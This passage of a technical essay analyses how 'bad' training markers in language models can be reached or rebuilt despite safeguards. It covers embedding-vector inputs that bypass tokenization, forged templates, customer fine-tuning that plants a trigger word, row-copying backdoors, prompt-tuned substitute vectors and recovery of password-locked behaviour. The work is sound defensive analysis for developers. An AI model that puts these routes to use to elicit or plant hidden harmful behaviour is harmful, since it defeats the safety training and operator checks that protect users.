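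Searching the token ids for @bad@ also fails when a caller sends input vectors. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a caller can send vectors without any ids, and the vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary. In a chat request, the server fills the caller's part of the prompt with placeholder tokens and then replaces them with the caller's vectors, so a search of the ids would find only placeholders there. NVIDIA's *Prompt embeddings* describes the same route through Dynamo, the company's serving system, as "bypassing tokenization".

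Both systems require the operator to turn the feature on with a flag. vLLM's documentation advises doing so only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the engine. The advice is at least as sound for keeping out markers. A server could compare each incoming vector with the marker's row and reject exact copies, but a caller could get around this by changing the numbers slightly. A looser comparison would also reject the marker's neighbours, some of which may be ordinary words.

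A caller gains more from sending vectors if they know the marker's row in the embedding matrix. If the service hosts a copy of an open model, the caller can read that row from the published weights. For a closed model, they would have to find several thousand numbers by trial and error, which is possible in principle but much harder than typing a string.

Outsiders can't tell how a text-only service handles forged markers. Chang and colleagues attacked Qwen3-8B with forged templates through a hosted service and succeeded in 65.9% of direct-harm cases. Zhan and colleagues got 84.8% on the same benchmark by placing the reserved ids themselves. The service might have been splitting some markers, but plain-text attacks also succeeded less often there (10.7% against 20.4%), so something else may have differed. Zhan and colleagues couldn't determine the cause because nobody outside the service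 can see its token ids.

### Fine-tuning by customers

Some providers train a private copy of the model on example conversations that a customer uploads, then host that copy for the customer. The customer can't access the weights but can influence them through the uploaded conversations. Published experiments don't cover hosted fine-tuning of a model with training markers, so the risks here are inferences.

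The most obvious way for a customer to get a reserved token into training data is to type the marker's spelling in the uploaded examples. If the provider encodes those examples with special-token matching on, the spelling becomes the reserved id, and the customer can pair it with any reply, including one that undoes safety training about it. Using the same encoder that protects prompts prevents this. The provider can then count the reserved ids in the encoded data and compare the total with the number its own template inserted.

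A customer can also teach the model a new cue without using the marker. Fifty examples in which a harmless word such as "lantern" precedes an abusive reply might be enough, since the model already knows how to write abuse from its marked pretraining data and only has to learn when to do it. Encoding doesn't prevent this, so the provider would have to read the examples or score them with the classifier that labelled the pretraining data.

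The least visible risk is that fine-tuning can teach the model to write bad text after the good marker. This happens if the template puts that marker before every reply in the customer's data and some of the replies are bad. A novelist who fine-tunes on dialogue full of insults would do this with no ill intent. The provider could score the replies and put the bad marker before the ones that fail, as in pretraining. The quarantine experiment by O'Brien, Young and colleagues gives some support for labelling fine-tuning data this way, because their label kept most of the risky advice out of ordinary replies. But the plain words "quarantine mode" then brought the advice back.

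### What someone with the weights can do

Once the weights are published, the operator no longer has a role. Anyone who has downloaded the model can reach the marked behaviour by several routes, and if the developer closes one, the next remains open.

The easiest way to find control tokens is to read the tokenizer file, which lists every added token by name. Seed-OSS-36B's file lists 128, few enough to try one at a time. A nameless token doesn't appear in that list, but its row is still in the embedding table. Zhan and colleagues used the lengths of the embedding vectors to pick out reserved tokens that had been through training. The same check would probably reveal a nameless token as a row that no text maps to but that is clearly in use.

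Once someone who holds the weights knows a control token's id, they can put it in a prompt. They run the encoder themselves, so they can leave special-token matching on or pass the id directly to a local engine. The developer's advice about encoding won't stop someone who wants the behaviour the token triggers.

The holder can also copy the marker's row over the row of an ordinary word. Typing that word then has exactly the same effect as the marker, and the tokenizer file shows nothing unusual. Someone could publish the altered model as a harmless variant of the original, and its users wouldn't know which word to avoid.

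Finally, the holder can train the model further to attach the behaviour to any cue or make it the default. This is the same operation as in the "lantern" example, except that no provider checks the data.

### Why deleting the marker before release probably fails

A developer might try to remove the marker from the model before publishing it. Deleting its entry from the tokenizer file removes only its text form, because the token's id and embedding row remain. A stronger approach also overwrites the row, for instance with zeros, so that the marked behaviour no longer has its own token.

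But overwriting the row doesn't change the layers after the embedding table, which all learned during conditional training to produce bad text in response to the original vector. Any other vector that affects those layers in a similar way should produce a similar result.

The vector swaps by Zhan and colleagues are the best evidence that such substitutes exist, although replacing a chat marker's vector with the nearest ordinary token's worked only on Llama-3.1 and not on Qwen3-8B. Other control tokens also worked as substitutes, but that result probably doesn't carry over to a deleted training marker. A chat marker may signal little more than the start of a new section, which many control tokens could do, whereas only something close to the bad marker's vector should signal that abusive text follows. Applying any of these results to a deleted training marker is an inference, because the swaps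 involved chat markers in models that still had them.

Someone who has the weights but doesn't know the deleted vector can't look up its neighbours. They can still try every token in the vocabulary, which for Qwen3-8B means 151,643 short generations, and score the output with a classifier. If no token works, they can build a vector with prompt tuning, an established technique that starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the model assigns a higher probability to a chosen set of texts, without changing the weights. Given a few hundred abusive sentences, prompt tuning would probably find a vector that does much of what the deleted one did, and vLLM would accept that vector as an input.

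The deletion still does some good for people who never try to get around it. Many businesses will put the downloaded model behind a chat window with default settings, which turn typed markers into reserved ids. If the published tokenizer has no entry for @bad@, their users can't produce its reserved id by typing it. The developer can get the same benefit by never giving the marker a spelling.

### Whether trained-in behaviour can be recovered

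No one has published an attempt to recover marked behaviour from a conditionally trained model after its developer removed the marker. The closest experiments involve behaviour that researchers hid on purpose.

For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to perform a task well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. A few high-quality demonstrations of the task were often enough to restore the good performance without the password. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even those locked with a different password. When the researchers could only score the model's answers, reinforcement learning on those scores still often worked.

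The password in these models does the job of a training marker, and the results suggest that someone without the password can recover the locked behaviour with only a small amount of training. The comparison is imperfect because Greenblatt and colleagues installed their locks by fine-tuning, which tends to leave weaker associations than pretraining does. They also locked a skill, whereas most models can already produce abusive or deceptive text but have learned to avoid it. If anything, that second difference seems to make such text easier to recover.

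*The Elicitation Game* (Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) built stronger locks than earlier work by combining a password with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to use the locked skill. Clever prompting still recovered the skill on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, prompting and steering the model's activations both failed, but fine-tuning succeeded. A lock that only fine-tuning can break is a reasonable defence for a hosted service but almost none for a released model, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune it.

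Tice and colleagues studied how far the effects of pretraining persist under later training. All four of their models had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training lowered misalignment overall, but differences between the models remained. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, against 9% for the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. Both were trained on the same safety examples, so the 25-point difference came from pretraining.

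Tice and colleagues connect this with earlier research on alignment elasticity, a tendency of models to resist further training and revert to habits they learned in pretraining. In their own data, the model with the best pretraining became slightly more misaligned after post-training. They blame a mismatch between the post-training safety data, which mostly covered toxicity and dangerous requests, and the pretraining documents, which covered deception and power-seeking. Later training that didn't address deception and power-seeking seems to have weakened what the model knew about them.

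If a released model follows the same pattern, fine-tuning it on something harmless, such as customer emails, could weaken the habits it learned in chat training and bring out more of what it learned in pretraining. For a conditionally trained model, that would include the association between @bad@ and bad text. But in the same study, a model trained on documents about misbehaving AI behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They also report that other ways of adding such documents did leave a lasting increase in bad behaviour, so the outcome seems to depend on when and how the model is trained on them.

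### Keeping the behaviour out of an open model

How much this matters depends on what the marker labels. If it labels badly formatted Python, anyone can be given access to it. If it labels insults, people could get them from many other models. Hazardous technical knowledge and a learned habit of deceiving users matter more, because they are harder for an outsider to add.

The safest course is never to train such material into a model whose weights will be public, and this option also has the most evidence behind it. Tice and colleagues used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI from their corpus. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which they replaced with others to keep the corpus the same size. On questions for which they had written no matching documents, the filtered model chose the misaligned option 22% of the time, compared with 40% for the unfiltered model.

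Adding documents about well-behaved AI without filtering worked better, bringing the same figure down to 6%. Combining the two methods gave about the same result. Average performance across seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. A developer who wants a well-behaved open model may therefore not need a marker for misbehaviour. However, the evidence comes from models of 6.9 billion parameters answering questions with two options. That setting is very different from a large agent using tools.

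For hazardous knowledge, the relevant test is whether someone who has the weights can train it back in. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper led by Kyle O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, compared an unfiltered model with models whose pretraining data the team had filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The unfiltered model later served as the ordinary model in Tice's comparison. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, but they could still use the information when it was in the prompt. Filtering would probably protect less against a behaviour such as rudeness, which takes far less data to teach.

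### Releasing a checkpoint without the marker

A developer that wants the marker in its hosted product but also wants to release open weights could train two models and release the one that never saw the marker. The released model should train on filtered data. If its data contains the bad text without labels, it is equivalent to the normally trained model that Korbak and colleagues used as their baseline. That baseline's samples were about 13 times as toxic on average as those of the conditionally trained model.

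The two models could share most of their training, which would avoid much of the compute needed to train everything twice. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout. A developer could pretrain one model on filtered data, save a copy for release, and introduce the marker and the marked documents only in the final stage of the hosted version. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. The last stage covered 50 billion of 550 billion tokens, so repeating it would take roughly 1,800 hours if compute time is proportional to the number of tokens.

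Nobody has reported doing this with a marker. Tice's late documents carried no labels, and in Korbak's experiment with late markers, both alignment and capability dropped for the first 100 million tokens. That is a small part of a 50-billion-token stage, but Korbak's models were far smaller than Tice's. Later training may also weaken a late marker more easily, as it did Maini's safety tag when the tag appeared only in fine-tuning. That would hurt the hosted version, because the good marker would weaken too.

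### Training the marker to be inert

Before release, the developer could train the model to behave after @bad@ as it does after the good marker. Unlike deletion, this changes the layers that respond to the vector. Xhonneux and colleagues did something similar in their red flag training, where one part of the loss trains the model to continue as though the flag weren't there. They did not test whether someone with the weights could reverse that training.

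This might work well against a user who types the marker, and it takes little effort to try. Against someone who holds the weights, the password experiments are discouraging, because models that had learned to withhold a skill used it again after a few demonstrations. The quarantine experiment suggests that even if the token itself becomes harmless, its meaning may have spread to ordinary phrases that the developer hasn't thought to train against. The developer should therefore test the inert model with paraphrases of the marker's name, substitute vectors and a short round of fine-tuning on marked text, and should measure how many examples it takes for the behaviour to return. The developer could then compare that number with the number an ordinary open model of the same size needs. If the two are close, the marked training has given holders little that they couldn't already get.

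### Accepting that every holder has it

If the misbehaviour that the marker labels is mild, the developer can publish the model as it is and assume that anyone who wants to use the marker will. Nobody has measured how much harm this has done, because no widely used open model is known to carry such a marker. The developer's main duty is then to the businesses that will run the model for other people. They need to know that the marker exists, what it labels, and which token id to block in prompts and outputs. They also need a tokenizer that won't produce the marker from typed text.

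Naming the marker in the release notes gives people who have the weights nothing they couldn't find in the tokenizer file or the embedding table. Leaving it out would mostly hurt honest operators, who would have no reason to look for an unexplained token among a hundred others.
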